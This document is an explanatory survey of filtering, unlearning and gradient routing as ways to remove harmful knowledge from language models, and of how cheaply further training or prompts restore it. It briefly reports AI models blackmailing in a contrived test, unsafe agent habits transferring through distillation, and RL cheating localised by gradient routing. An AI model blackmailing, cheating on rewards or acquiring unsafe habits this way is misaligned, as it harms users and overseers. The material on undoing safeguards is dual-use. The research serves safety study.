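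Moonshot, a Chinese developer, reported scores in October 2026. Before releasing its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training text and from the environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, according to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026). Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that would let anyone do more than was already possible with an open model.

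Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results of the company's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous version | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and made the model perform worse than a rival that was already available. By that standard, Moonshot met its aim. But the released model still solved four tasks in five, and its improvement over its predecessor was far larger than the loss from the cuts.

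The new model is Kimi K3 with much more training, so K3 was its seed model. Removing text from the later training could not remove anything K3 had already learned. Exploiting a software flaw also depends heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

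## Can a model produce harm that none of its training text contained?

Suppose a filter removed every abusive post and every statement of an unwanted fact from the training text. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), a position paper on the misuse of safety methods, argues that a model cannot generate information that was absent from pretraining unless someone adds it later, through further training or in the prompt. This is true of arbitrary facts. For example, a model that never trained on a forum member's telephone number can only guess it. But text can imply a fact without stating it. Even if every page recommending that babies sleep on their stomachs were removed, a news article might still report that doctors had reversed their advice and now wanted babies to sleep on their backs. The earlier advice is easy to infer from that report.

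### Inferring a withheld fact

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) tested whether a model can make such an inference when the clues are spread over thousands of documents. The researchers gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on the distances and directions between these cities and others. Many places are 16,900 km from Sydney, so that distance alone doesn't identify Paris, but all the distances together do. The researchers used only comparison cities at least 2,000 km away, so that nearby places wouldn't reveal the city, and added noise to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them to figures it had memorised.

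Each model trained on about 5,000 statements per city. The researchers then asked which city City 50337 was and what people ate there, without including distances in the prompt or allowing written reasoning. Averaged over ten fine-tuned models, GPT-3.5 named the right city 56% of the time. When the options were foods from the right country and its neighbours, it gave the correct food a probability of 57%. The training text included no questions of either kind.

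The other four tasks used more abstract facts:

| Hidden fact | Training text | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| How often a coin lands heads | Single coin flips | Low accuracy, but models trained on 70% and 80% coins gave distinguishable answers in 22 of 24 cases |
| 19 arithmetic rules, such as *x* + 14 | Inputs and outputs | Wrote out most of the simple rules, struggled with more complex ones |
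| An unnamed pair of rules, used at random | Inputs and outputs | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Whether each of several variables is 0 or 1 | Whether sums of them are odd or even | 80% probability on the correct value |

Distinguishing a 70% coin from an 80% one with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips, so the models must have combined evidence from many documents. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the team gave both models. Putting up to 200 training examples in the prompt worked less well than training on them, and it failed for the cities. Treutlein and colleagues take this as a sign that the models worked out the hidden facts during training, which leaves no written reasoning for a developer to inspect.

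"Connecting the Dots" concluded in 2024 that models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way, because doing so would require much more complex inferences. That judgement is less reliable now that models are far more capable and usually reason in writing before they answer. Still, the experiments' design limits what the results imply about a filtered corpus. Thousands of clues pointed to the same fact and used the same code name, whereas real clues are fewer, vary in wording and are scattered among unrelated documents. GPT-3.5 had also already learned about Paris, and attaching a new label to a familiar city is easier than discovering something that no document has stated. The arithmetic tasks come closer to discovery, since models also learned rules with large random constants, such as *x* + 883, which they had probably rarely seen before.

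A later experiment with GPT-4o had mixed results. Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025), in *Out-of-Context Abduction*, fine-tuned the model on descriptions of three invented chatbots. Pangolin answers in German, Albatross gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. They then gave the model a conversation in which it had apparently behaved like one of these chatbots, and asked for its name. GPT-4o could infer "Pangolin" from German answers but did badly with the other two. Examples full of vowels made it less likely to answer "Axolotl" than no examples did. The smaller GPT-4o mini struggled with all three.

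If a model can infer harmful information from the remaining text, knowledge-level forgetting fails but data-level forgetting still holds, because a reference model never trained on the parenting forum could draw the same conclusion from the same news article. Separate experts might offer some protection, because clues in medical papers and clues in news articles would train different models. The experiments above did not test this, and the protection would disappear if the seed corpus contained both sets of clues.

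### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

A user can also give a model the knowledge that its developer removed. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, argue that this undermines any attempt to control what a model does by controlling what it has learned. Their paper has no experiments, but it sets out the reasoning with an example about animals. Basic facts combine to define concepts:

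- Something with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat.
- A cat that is big and striped is a tiger.
- Something big and striped that gallops is a zebra.

Suppose a developer perfectly removes the concept of a tiger from a model. The model still has "cat", as well as "big" and "striped", which it needs for zebras. If a user writes that a tiger is a big, striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing "striped" as well would make this harder, but it would also make the model worse at reasoning about zebras.

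Let *M* be the original model, *M̂* the model after removal and *X̂* a set of questions about the removed subject. Shumailov and colleagues' claim is that some prompt exists for which

$$M(\hat{X}) \approx \hat{M}(\text{prompt} + \hat{X})$$

With the right prompt, the model answers roughly as if the developer had removed nothing. This applies even to exact unlearning. The best any removal method can produce is a model that never trained on the unwanted text, and that model can still use a definition given in its prompt. Li and colleagues' guarantee therefore does not protect against a user who supplies the missing information, even when all its conditions are met.

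The risk depends on how much the user has to supply. A user who pastes in a complete weapons protocol gains little, so the more worrying case is a user who supplies only a definition and lets the model derive the rest. Shumailov and colleagues describe a developer who removes every use of the word "bomb". A user then describes a substance with certain properties, and a model that knows enough chemistry and can reason well enough works out a recipe. Because this depends on the model's general ability, the risk should grow as models improve, even if filters improve too.

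An experiment with old text gives some idea of how far a model can go beyond what it was trained on. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They tested whether such models could learn to program in Python, a modern programming language, from a few sample programs in the prompt. With 100 attempts at each problem, the models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than models trained on the modern web. Every correct solution from the models trained on old text was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the samples. For example, one prompt contained a function that moved each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the reverse function by changing a plus sign to a minus. Results improved slowly with model size.

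Some later material got past the filter into the old text, so the model had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War. Such leaks are unlikely to have included Python, and they would make the model look more capable than it should.

Talkie had almost none of the knowledge surrounding the missing subject, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which did well when given a biology abstract, had most of it. This suggests that prompts can restore a missing fact much more easily than a missing field. A precise filter that removes dangerous virology and spares ordinary biology keeps the model useful, but it also leaves most of the knowledge the model needs to use a fact supplied in a prompt.

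Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers must also filter prompts and outputs, but warn that these filters also have limits. A user can split a harmful task into questions that look innocent separately. A refusal can also help the user by confirming that a particular chemical recipe is dangerous. *Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) likewise treats filtering a finished system's inputs and outputs as one kind of control, alongside changes to the training data and the training method.

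Knowledge-level forgetting is meant partly to stop a model from using certain information, and supplying that information in the prompt defeats this aim. Doing so can also defeat behaviour-level forgetting. It does not affect data-level forgetting, which is why Shumailov and colleagues exclude privacy from their argument. If a forum member's posts have been removed from a model, another user who pastes them into a prompt does not put them back into its parameters.

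### Behaviour that needs no special facts

A model may learn rudeness, bias or deceit from text that no toxicity filter would flag. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat fine-tuned models on answers to 200 dry economics questions. When the answers leaned left or right, the models went on to express left-wing or right-wing views on very different subjects. Answers about music, such as a preference for country music, had a similar effect. So did data meant to resemble what real customers might use, such as replies from a human resources department.

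Descriptions of a behaviour can also make it easier for a model to learn that behaviour. In a second experiment, Imran and colleagues trained GPT-4o on answers with more and more words beginning with vowels. A version first trained on the description of Axolotl learned the habit more strongly than one that wasn't. An encyclopaedia article about how online trolls write might likewise make it easier to train a model to write like one, though a single invented chatbot is weak evidence for that.

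*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found that heavier toxicity filtering reduced toxic output but made models worse at identifying toxicity. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) found that filtering can also make toxicity harder to reduce later. It tested several methods of reducing toxicity on models pretrained with increasing amounts of toxic text. Models with more toxic text in pretraining produced more of it at first, but responded better to these methods.

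The proposed reason is that more toxic examples make the model's internal representation of toxicity less entangled with its other representations. In a simplified case, a model trained on very little abuse might represent abuse, slang and anger in nearly the same way, so a correction that suppresses abuse would also suppress slang and anger. With more examples, the three become easier to separate, and a correction can target abuse alone. However, too much toxic text seems to make toxicity harder to control again. The study covered only toxicity, so it doesn't establish that deceit, for example, works the same way.

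*Safety Pretraining* (2025) favours cleaned training text, but its method goes beyond deletion by having a language model rewrite harmful passages in forms that keep the ideas and explain the harm. In one form, a parent discusses the passage with a middle-school child, rephrasing anything harmful and explaining why it is sensitive. Each sentence has to be safe even out of context. Rewriting the forum's hate speech this way might teach a model to recognise a prejudice without giving it insults to copy.

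Both approaches rest on the idea that simply deleting the abuse discards something useful. They differ on whether the model should be trained on the original abuse or only on an account of it. Leaving the abuse in is riskier for a developer who publishes a model's weights, because the model's safety then depends on a later correction that users may be able to undo. If the model stays on the developer's own servers, the finding about easier correction is a reasonable argument against removing every toxic post.

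Developers can also reduce at least some misaligned behaviour by adding examples of good behaviour, not only by removing bad ones. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes inserting artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems into the training text. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a research round-up, this cut misaligned behaviour from 45% to 9%, while existing discussion of AI in the training text had made it worse. The method had little effect on general ability and did not obviously require special filtering of the other text.

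These findings create a conflict for a developer of modular models. Toxic text in the seed corpus might make every expert easier to correct, but deleting an expert later could not remove that text's influence. If the toxic text is confined to one expert, the developer can remove it by deleting that expert, but loses any benefit the text provided. Rewriting the forum's posts for the seed corpus does not fully resolve the conflict, because the rewritten versions still derive from the posts. If the developer later has to remove the forum completely, the seed model fails at the data level even though its corpus contains no abusive sentences.

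### Traits passed on by a teacher model

A model can pick up another model's behaviour by training on text the other model wrote, sometimes when the text shows no visible sign of that behaviour. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues that introduced the term "subliminal learning". They told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. Although this training data contained no mention of cats, the student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal. The effect appeared reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in the small open model Qwen2.5-7B.

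One possible explanation is that training on a teacher's output moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's, so the student may come to share behaviour that the training text never expressed. This would make most sense when both began as copies of the same model, which is how researchers usually define the effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* instead attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. If this is right, Branch-Train-Merge may be less exposed to the effect, because it trains all of an expert's parameters. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders cannot easily settle the question for its models.

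Transfer also occurs with more practical text. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) studied records of AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. The researchers filtered the records of a teacher with an unsafe habit and trained students on the rest. The students still picked up the habit, even though the filter removed between 39% and 84% of that teacher's records, compared with at most 3 of 400 for either of two control teachers.

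The unsafe teacher's terse writing style does not seem to explain why its habit transferred. Its plans averaged 9 to 14 words, against about 65 for the original model, and a simple test based on word counts separated the two sets of records perfectly. But the control teachers wrote in the same terse style, and their students behaved almost normally in conversations of several turns. The transfer also did not require heavy filtering, since it still occurred with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the filter kept most of the records.

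Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (2026) compares deleting suspect examples with having another model rewrite them. SFT, or supervised fine-tuning, means training a model on example answers to prompts. The team took 10,000 prompts from the training data of the open model Olmo 3 and collected several sets of answers. One was Olmo's original set, written by two other open models, and another came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. They trained the raw version of a smaller model, Gemini 3 Flash, on each set and tested it for three traits:

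- Date confusion, or doubting that the year is really 2026.
- Blackmail in a highly contrived workplace scenario.
- Negative emotion after a user repeatedly tells the model that it is wrong.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini had written the answers but not when the model trained on Olmo's set, even though the prompts were identical. The team then looked for the examples responsible. For date confusion, the important ones were 734 prompts for which at least one of the two answers mentioned a date:

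| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other prompts | Date confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's | Olmo's | Occurred |
| Olmo's | Gemini's | Did not occur |
| Deleted, along with the prompts | Gemini's | Almost unchanged |

Blackmail followed the same pattern with 540 role-play prompts. When the examples were deleted, the model evidently generalized from the rest of Gemini's answers, whereas Olmo's answers taught it a different response. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts that one of the models had refused was enough to increase blackmail.

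Changing the teacher did not reduce every trait. Negative emotion depended little on which model wrote the answers, though it fell when the prompts changed. Google DeepMind also counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning as the cause, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash did not start from the same parameters. Milder versions of each trait, too faint for a filter to detect, may have remained in the other answers. The model may also have inferred from Gemini's answers what sort of assistant would write them and adopted that assistant's other habits.

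One language model can influence another without writing any of its training text. During part of talkie's later training, Levine and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude judged better. After this training, a smaller version of talkie wrote in listicles, the numbered-list articles common on modern websites.

Teacher transfer prevents behaviour-level forgetting, and also data-level forgetting if the teacher trained on the removed text. This is a particular problem for modular models when their experts start from the same seed model, because subliminal learning should be most likely then. For example, if the forum expert writes practice questions and answers for a new family health expert with the same seed, deleting the forum expert and filtering out every rude answer would not remove the forum expert's influence on the new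 one. The developer would have to retrain the family health expert, as with an expert that descends from a deleted one.

Provenance labels for model-written text should therefore record which model wrote it and, where the developer knows them, that model's training sources. A developer who uses another company's model as the teacher usually doesn't know its sources and can't promise that the forum had no influence. If the developer is concerned only about behaviour, the Google DeepMind results suggest keeping the prompts and having a different model answer them. The new teacher will have traits of its own, so the developer should test it for the unwanted behaviour before using its answers.

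## Does the ignorance last when the model is trained further?

Excluding text from the seed corpus affects what a model knows when seed training ends. Developers usually train the model further, and anyone who downloads its weights can do the same. How long the ignorance lasts depends partly on whether the model never learned the subject or learned it and then had it suppressed.

### Absence and suppression

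Developers suppress knowledge by training a finished model not to use it. They may train it to refuse questions or use RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning), which scrambles the model's internal representations of one subject and is meant to leave the rest unchanged. Much of the knowledge stays in the parameters. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that compares such changes to a thin "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

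Further training can restore knowledge that a model has but suppresses, even if the new text is unrelated to the subject. But unrelated text cannot supply facts that the model never learned. This would explain why training on Wikipedia restored the biology knowledge that circuit breaking had suppressed, but taught no biology to the models trained on filtered data.

A suppressed model can look much more ignorant than it is. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) applied RMU to a 521-million-parameter model already trained on text filtered to remove medicine. Before RMU, its perplexity on medical papers was about 1.3 times that of an unfiltered model. RMU raised this to about 27 times, but the model then needed only 40% more training on medical papers to catch up. Rathi and Radford compared RMU alone with filtering alone at 1.8 billion parameters. Undoing their strongest token filter took 13 times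 as much medical text as undoing RMU, though undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much.

Filtering does not stop a model from learning a filtered subject later. The model still knows English and neighbouring subjects, which help it learn from later text. When *Deep Ignorance* came out, one of its lead researchers said in a University of Oxford (2025) announcement that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Two studies from late 2026 suggest that this was too strong as a general claim.

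### Removing viruses from protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to predict hidden letters in these strings, and researchers use it for tasks such as estimating how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually publish the weights of these models, and some already exclude viral proteins from the training data as a precaution.

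Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute and several universities, tested this precaution in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. They trained models of five sizes on about 50 million proteins, with and without various groups of viral proteins. The narrowest filter removed proteins from viruses that infect humans, about 0.1% of the data. The broadest removed all viral proteins and any others that closely resembled them, 4.8% of the data. A public database records which organism each protein comes from, so the labels were far better than those a classifier can give web pages.

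The table shows the results for the broadest filter. The last column gives the cost of training the filtered model on viral proteins until it matched the unfiltered one, with processors rented at $4 an hour each.

| Parameters | Rise in perplexity on viral proteins | Cost of catching up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.7% | Under $0.15 |
| 35 million | 2% | Under $0.15 |
| 150 million | 9% | $1–1.50 |
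| 650 million | 17% | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 30% | $47–79 |

Filtering had more effect on larger models because the unfiltered ones improved faster with size on viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest sizes, models trained without viral proteins improved only 36% as much as unfiltered models at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, but 99% as much for other proteins.

Near-copies also mattered more as the models grew. Removing the non-viral lookalikes as well as the viral proteins made no measurable difference at the two smallest sizes, but at 3 billion parameters it increased the rise in log-perplexity by about half. If the same is true of text, a large model could learn more from a repost that a small seed model barely learns from.

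The filter's effect varied widely between virus families, so a developer who looked only at the average might wrongly conclude that it had worked for all of them. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for over three-quarters of the largest model's extra log-perplexity when the filter removed all viral proteins. They were also the only family for which the researchers could be confident that predictions about mutations had worsened.

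Further training on the removed proteins restored average performance at every model size. It slightly harmed predictions about other proteins, raising perplexity by 1–3% at 650 million parameters. The dollar figures leave out the cost of finding and preparing the data, but most of the relevant proteins are in public databases. The training cost rose with model size. It clearly isn't a real obstacle at 3 billion parameters, but Maiwald and colleagues suggest that it could become one for much larger models.

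Even training on permitted data restored some of the lost ability. After the researchers trained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins, it predicted mutations in viral proteins better, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same training, so most of the gap between the two remained.

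Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and for less than a third as many steps as the published models they imitated. The effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped. They also measured predictions about proteins, which may be a poor measure of how much a model could help someone cause harm. The finding about recovery has some independent support, since *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models of genomes could quickly regain excluded knowledge in some cases.

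### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Glarou and Jaggi asked whether a developer could make relearning harder by using the removed text as a negative example. Like Rathi and Radford, they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of up to 1.03 billion parameters on educational web pages.

Their method, DETER, has two parts:

1. A classifier ranks the documents by medical content, and the developer removes the top 20% of the corpus, measured in tokens. In a test, this caught 99% of medical documents, although more than half of the documents it removed were not medical.
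2. Ordinary training then runs on the rest. After every 50 steps, the developer takes one step in the opposite direction on the most medical of the removed documents, adjusting the parameters to make their tokens less probable. This adds about 2% to the computation.

To measure resistance to relearning, Glarou and Jaggi trained each finished model on medical papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research. They counted how many training tokens it needed before it could predict unseen papers as well as an unfiltered model. The last column below shows the damage to biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep. Damage is the extra log-perplexity on correct answers to biology questions, compared with filtering alone.

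| Parameters | Tokens to catch up, filtering alone | Tokens to catch up, with suppression | Ratio | Added cost to biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13M | 0.39M | 3 | 0.52 |
| 224 million | 0.12M | 0.47M | 4 | 0.43 |
| 521 million | 0.12M | 1.58M | 14 | 0.30 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10M | 2.09M | 20 | 0.15 |

Suppression therefore worked better in larger models and did less damage to their performance on biology. Part of the improvement in the last row may come from the weaker suppression the researchers used at that size. Filtering alone also harms that performance. With both filtering and suppression, the largest model's perplexity on correct biology answers was about 1.8 times the unfiltered model's.

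The timing of suppression mattered a lot. At 521 million parameters, applying the same kind of reversed training to a finished filtered model made it only about 5% harder to retrain, but applying it throughout pretraining made the model 14 times harder to retrain. Glarou and Jaggi don't know why. Perhaps a finished model has already organised its knowledge in a way that makes medicine easy to recover, and suppression from the start prevents this.

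Starting suppression 60% of the way through pretraining raised the ratio at that size from 14 to 16, but it did more damage to biology. The researchers suggest that a model must learn to tell medicine from neighbouring subjects before suppression can target it precisely, and that larger models may learn this earlier.

Even after a twentyfold increase, the obstacle is small. The 2.09 million tokens are about 0.01% of what the largest model trained on. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues assumed, processing them would cost about four cents, not counting trial runs to find good settings.

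DETER is also incompatible with data-level forgetting. If a developer used it to suppress the parenting forum in a seed model, the forum's posts would still help determine the model's parameters, even though training would steer the model away from them. The model might be less likely to write abuse, but the developer could no longer say that the model had never been trained on the posts. A member who wanted their posts erased would have grounds to object.

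### Why *Deep Ignorance* seemed to last longer

O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 305 million tokens of further training, about 3,000 times what Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model needed to catch up. The studies differ in several ways:

| | *Deep Ignorance* | DETER study, filtering alone | Protein study, broadest filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Biology related to weapons | Medicine | Viral proteins |
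| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1.03 billion | 3 billion |
| Data removed | 8.4% of web documents | 20% of tokens | 4.8% of proteins |
| Measure | Multiple-choice questions | Predicting medical papers | Predicting viral proteins |
| Further training | 305 million tokens | 0.10 million | About 0.8–1.3 billion |
| Result | Had not caught up | Caught up | Caught up |

The most important difference is probably the measure. When Glarou and Jaggi's filtered model with 521 million parameters had caught up with the unfiltered model on PubMed papers, it was no better at medical questions. Its log-perplexity on the correct answers was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 before the extra training. It had apparently learned the vocabulary and layout of medical papers without learning much medicine. A test like the one in *Deep Ignorance* would probably have shown no recovery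 at that point.

Glarou and Jaggi recorded when a model caught up, while O'Brien and colleagues stopped after a fixed amount of training. O'Brien, in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, says the filtered model was still well below the unfiltered one. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the settings that let each model catch up fastest, and a similar search might have made the *Deep Ignorance* models learn faster.

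Filter strictness probably explains little, since both text filters removed nearly all of the relevant documents in their own tests. The subject may matter more. Medicine is a broad subject whose vocabulary appears throughout a general corpus, so a filtered model already has much of what it needs to read a medical paper. The effect of model size is unclear. The number of tokens needed to undo filtering fell slightly with size in the DETER study but rose with size in the protein study. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed a smaller share of their original training computation to catch up.

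The difference in financial cost is much smaller. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the *Deep Ignorance* training runs cost about $50, roughly the same as for their own largest model. Finding suitable text would be the harder part in *Deep Ignorance*, whereas proteins and medical papers are easy to get.

### Adding or updating an expert

Modular models make it easy to add knowledge, including knowledge the developer deliberately removed. Suppose the developer has kept the parenting forum out of the seed corpus and deleted the forum expert. Later, the developer adds a family health expert trained on a new web crawl, which contains reposts of the forum's threads. The seed model and the older experts haven't changed, so the developer's promises about them are still true. But in an ensemble, the new expert will get most of the weight whenever it predicts a forum-style conversation best,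 so the system can produce the forum's material again.

Updating an existing expert can have the same effect. Training on text that contains none of the removed material might too, since the protein model improved on viruses after training on other proteins. A filter that checks each new document for forum posts would not prevent this.

Li and colleagues' guarantee can therefore cover only a fixed set of weights. If the parameters after deletion are θ and someone trains them on new text *N*, the result is

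$$\theta' = \mathrm{Train}(\theta, N)$$

The proof that θ does not depend on the forum extends to θ′ only if *N* doesn't depend on the forum either. Even then, independent text can teach the model the same facts or habits, so the proof doesn't guarantee ignorance at the knowledge or behaviour levels. A developer should limit any promise to a particular version of the seed model, experts and mixing weights, and check again whenever one of them changes.

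The modular design makes mistakes easier to reverse. If the developer froze everything else while training the family health expert, they can recover the earlier version exactly by deleting that expert and restoring the old mixing weights. With a single model, they would need a copy saved before the update.

### Who controls the weights

If a model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer decides which experts to add and whether customers may train it further. The developer can also screen customers' training files, filter the model's answers and withdraw a version that turns out badly. Ignorance in the weights is one safeguard among several, and the developer's own next update may be the main threat to it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a developer could keep sensitive knowledge out of the weights and store it in a separate database that the model could access only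 when serving trusted users.

A developer who publishes the weights gives up most of this control, because anyone can then train a new expert from the seed model. Deleting an expert after release affects only the developer's own copy and later downloads, so the developer has to decide before publishing what to remove. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026) concludes that filtering tends to slow or deter people who want to misuse open biological models, rather than stop them.

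How much later training matters depends on why the developer removed the text. If the aim was to stop strangers from generating abuse, someone can defeat it by training a new expert on public hate speech with little compute. But if the developer removed a forum member's posts at their request, those posts still have no influence on the published weights, whatever someone else later trains a copy on.

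## Can training be arranged so that mislabelled text does less damage?

When a filter misses some of the forum's posts and they enter the seed corpus, deleting the forum expert doesn't remove what the seed model learned from them. Knowledge localisation is a training method that reduces the damage from such errors. The developer trains on the posts that the filter found, but lets them change only a designated set of parameters, then deletes those parameters after training. Posts that the filter missed tend to change mostly the same parameters, so the deletion also removes much of what the model learned from them.

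### How localisation works

For each piece of training text, a program calculates a gradient, a list of numbers that says how each parameter should change to make the text more probable. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, proposed blocking some of these changes, depending on the text. In its simplest form, the rule is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta\; m(x) \odot g(x)$$

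where *g*(*x*) is the gradient for text *x*, η is the step size, and *m*(*x*) is a mask, multiplied in entry by entry. The mask has a 1 for every parameter that the text may change and a 0 for every other. For a post that the filter has labelled, only the designated parameters get a 1. For unlabelled text, every parameter does.

Cloud and colleagues used this to remove stories about forests and trees from a small model trained on children's stories, in three steps:

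1. Expand: add new, randomly initialised neurons to some of the layers.
2. Route: train the model from scratch, steering what it learns from forest stories towards the new neurons.
3. Ablate: delete the new neurons, then train very briefly on the other stories to repair the damage.

Cloud and colleagues argue for routing over filtering, even when a developer's labels are good enough for either, because routing also affects text nobody labelled. They call this effect absorption. In one experiment, they trained a 303-million-parameter model and restricted learning for a single token, "California". In the middle layers, only the parameters that write to one internal channel could learn to predict it. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that channel included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had not routed any of these.

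Absorption plausibly happens because the designated parameters, once they have learned from the labelled forum posts, also help to predict a similar post whose label was missed. Training pushes the model towards the correct token in proportion to one minus the probability that the model already gives it. If the rest of the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1, and the designated parameters raise this to 0.7, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.3, so the other parameters have less to learn from the missed post.

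But absorption is only a tendency. The mask for an unlabelled post is all ones, so the post can still change parameters that the developer will keep. How much it changes them presumably depends on how closely it resembles the labelled posts. If a filter misses one post in ten at random, plenty of similar posts will still be labelled, but if it never recognises sarcastic abuse, the designated parameters will have no labelled examples of it to learn from. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, found that localisation can still work when a monitor always misses certain kinds of cheating, though they trained models that were already pretrained.

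### SGTM

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called SGTM (selective gradient masking). It reserves a few attention heads and feedforward units in every layer for the unwanted subject, and sorts the training text into three groups:

| Text | Active parameters | Parameters that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently labelled as unwanted | All | Designated only |
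| Confidently labelled as wanted | All except designated | All except designated |
| Everything else | All | All |

Training some of the wanted text with the designated parameters switched off teaches the rest of the model to manage without them.

These rules don't meet the conditions for exact removal, even if every label is correct. The designated parameters are active while the model trains on "everything else", so what they learned from the forum affects how the other parameters adjust. This is a form of joint training, and deleting the designated parameters can't undo its effect on the rest.

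Shilov and colleagues tested SGTM with deliberately wrong labels. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on English children's stories and their Spanish translations, and tried to remove the model's knowledge of Spanish. They reserved about 3% of the heads and units in each layer for Spanish. They hid the labels of some Spanish stories so that these went into "everything else", as if a filter had missed them.

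With 20% of the Spanish text hidden, the model trained on about 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English stories and 965,000 tokens of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues call the ratio of these numbers leakage:

$$\text{leakage} = \frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.007$$

Filtering has a leakage of 1 by definition, because a model learns from missed text exactly as it does from any other text. SGTM's leakage stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was mislabelled. Larger models had lower leakage across the four sizes tested, from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

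This result is striking, but the test conditions were favourable. Spanish and English have mostly different vocabularies, so a model can easily tell them apart. The researchers also chose the hidden stories at random, so the labelled stories were just like them. But abuse shares most of its words with ordinary posts, and filters miss some kinds of abuse much more often than others.

With 1% of the Spanish hidden, the model trained with SGTM forgot Spanish almost as well as one trained with a perfect filter, and better than one trained with a filter that caught 99%. But its English was slightly worse, at about the level the 99% filter's model reached after 80% of its training. SGTM had no advantage over a filter that caught all the Spanish.

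Shilov and colleagues looked for direct evidence of absorption by measuring how much new stories would change each group of parameters without a mask. As expected, Spanish stories mainly affected the designated parameters. But the other parameters would have changed by similar amounts in response to Spanish and English. The researchers suggest that the direction of the changes matters as well as their size. The check supports absorption but doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked, because they ran it on a model trained with perfect labels.

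### Removing biology from Wikipedia

A second experiment used real labelling errors. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using the topics Wikipedia's own classifier assigns to articles. Articles classed as medicine or chemistry also contain some biology, so labels for whole articles were bound to miss part of it.

They compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict one also removed medicine, chemistry and environment. For each kind of text, the table shows what fraction of its training computation an ordinary model would need to match each method's performance.

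| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | 95% |

SGTM removed more biology than the strict filter while keeping much more of the related subjects. It is less clear whether the extra removal is worthwhile, since even the weak filter left only 5% of the biology, but Shilov and colleagues argue that larger models could learn a lot from the few documents that escape a filter.

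SGTM set the model back on general subjects by the equivalent of about 5% of its training computation, or 6% by another figure in the paper. The gap between SGTM and the filtered models is wider because the filtered models trained for the same number of steps on less varied text, and so used the steps saved on biology to learn about other subjects.

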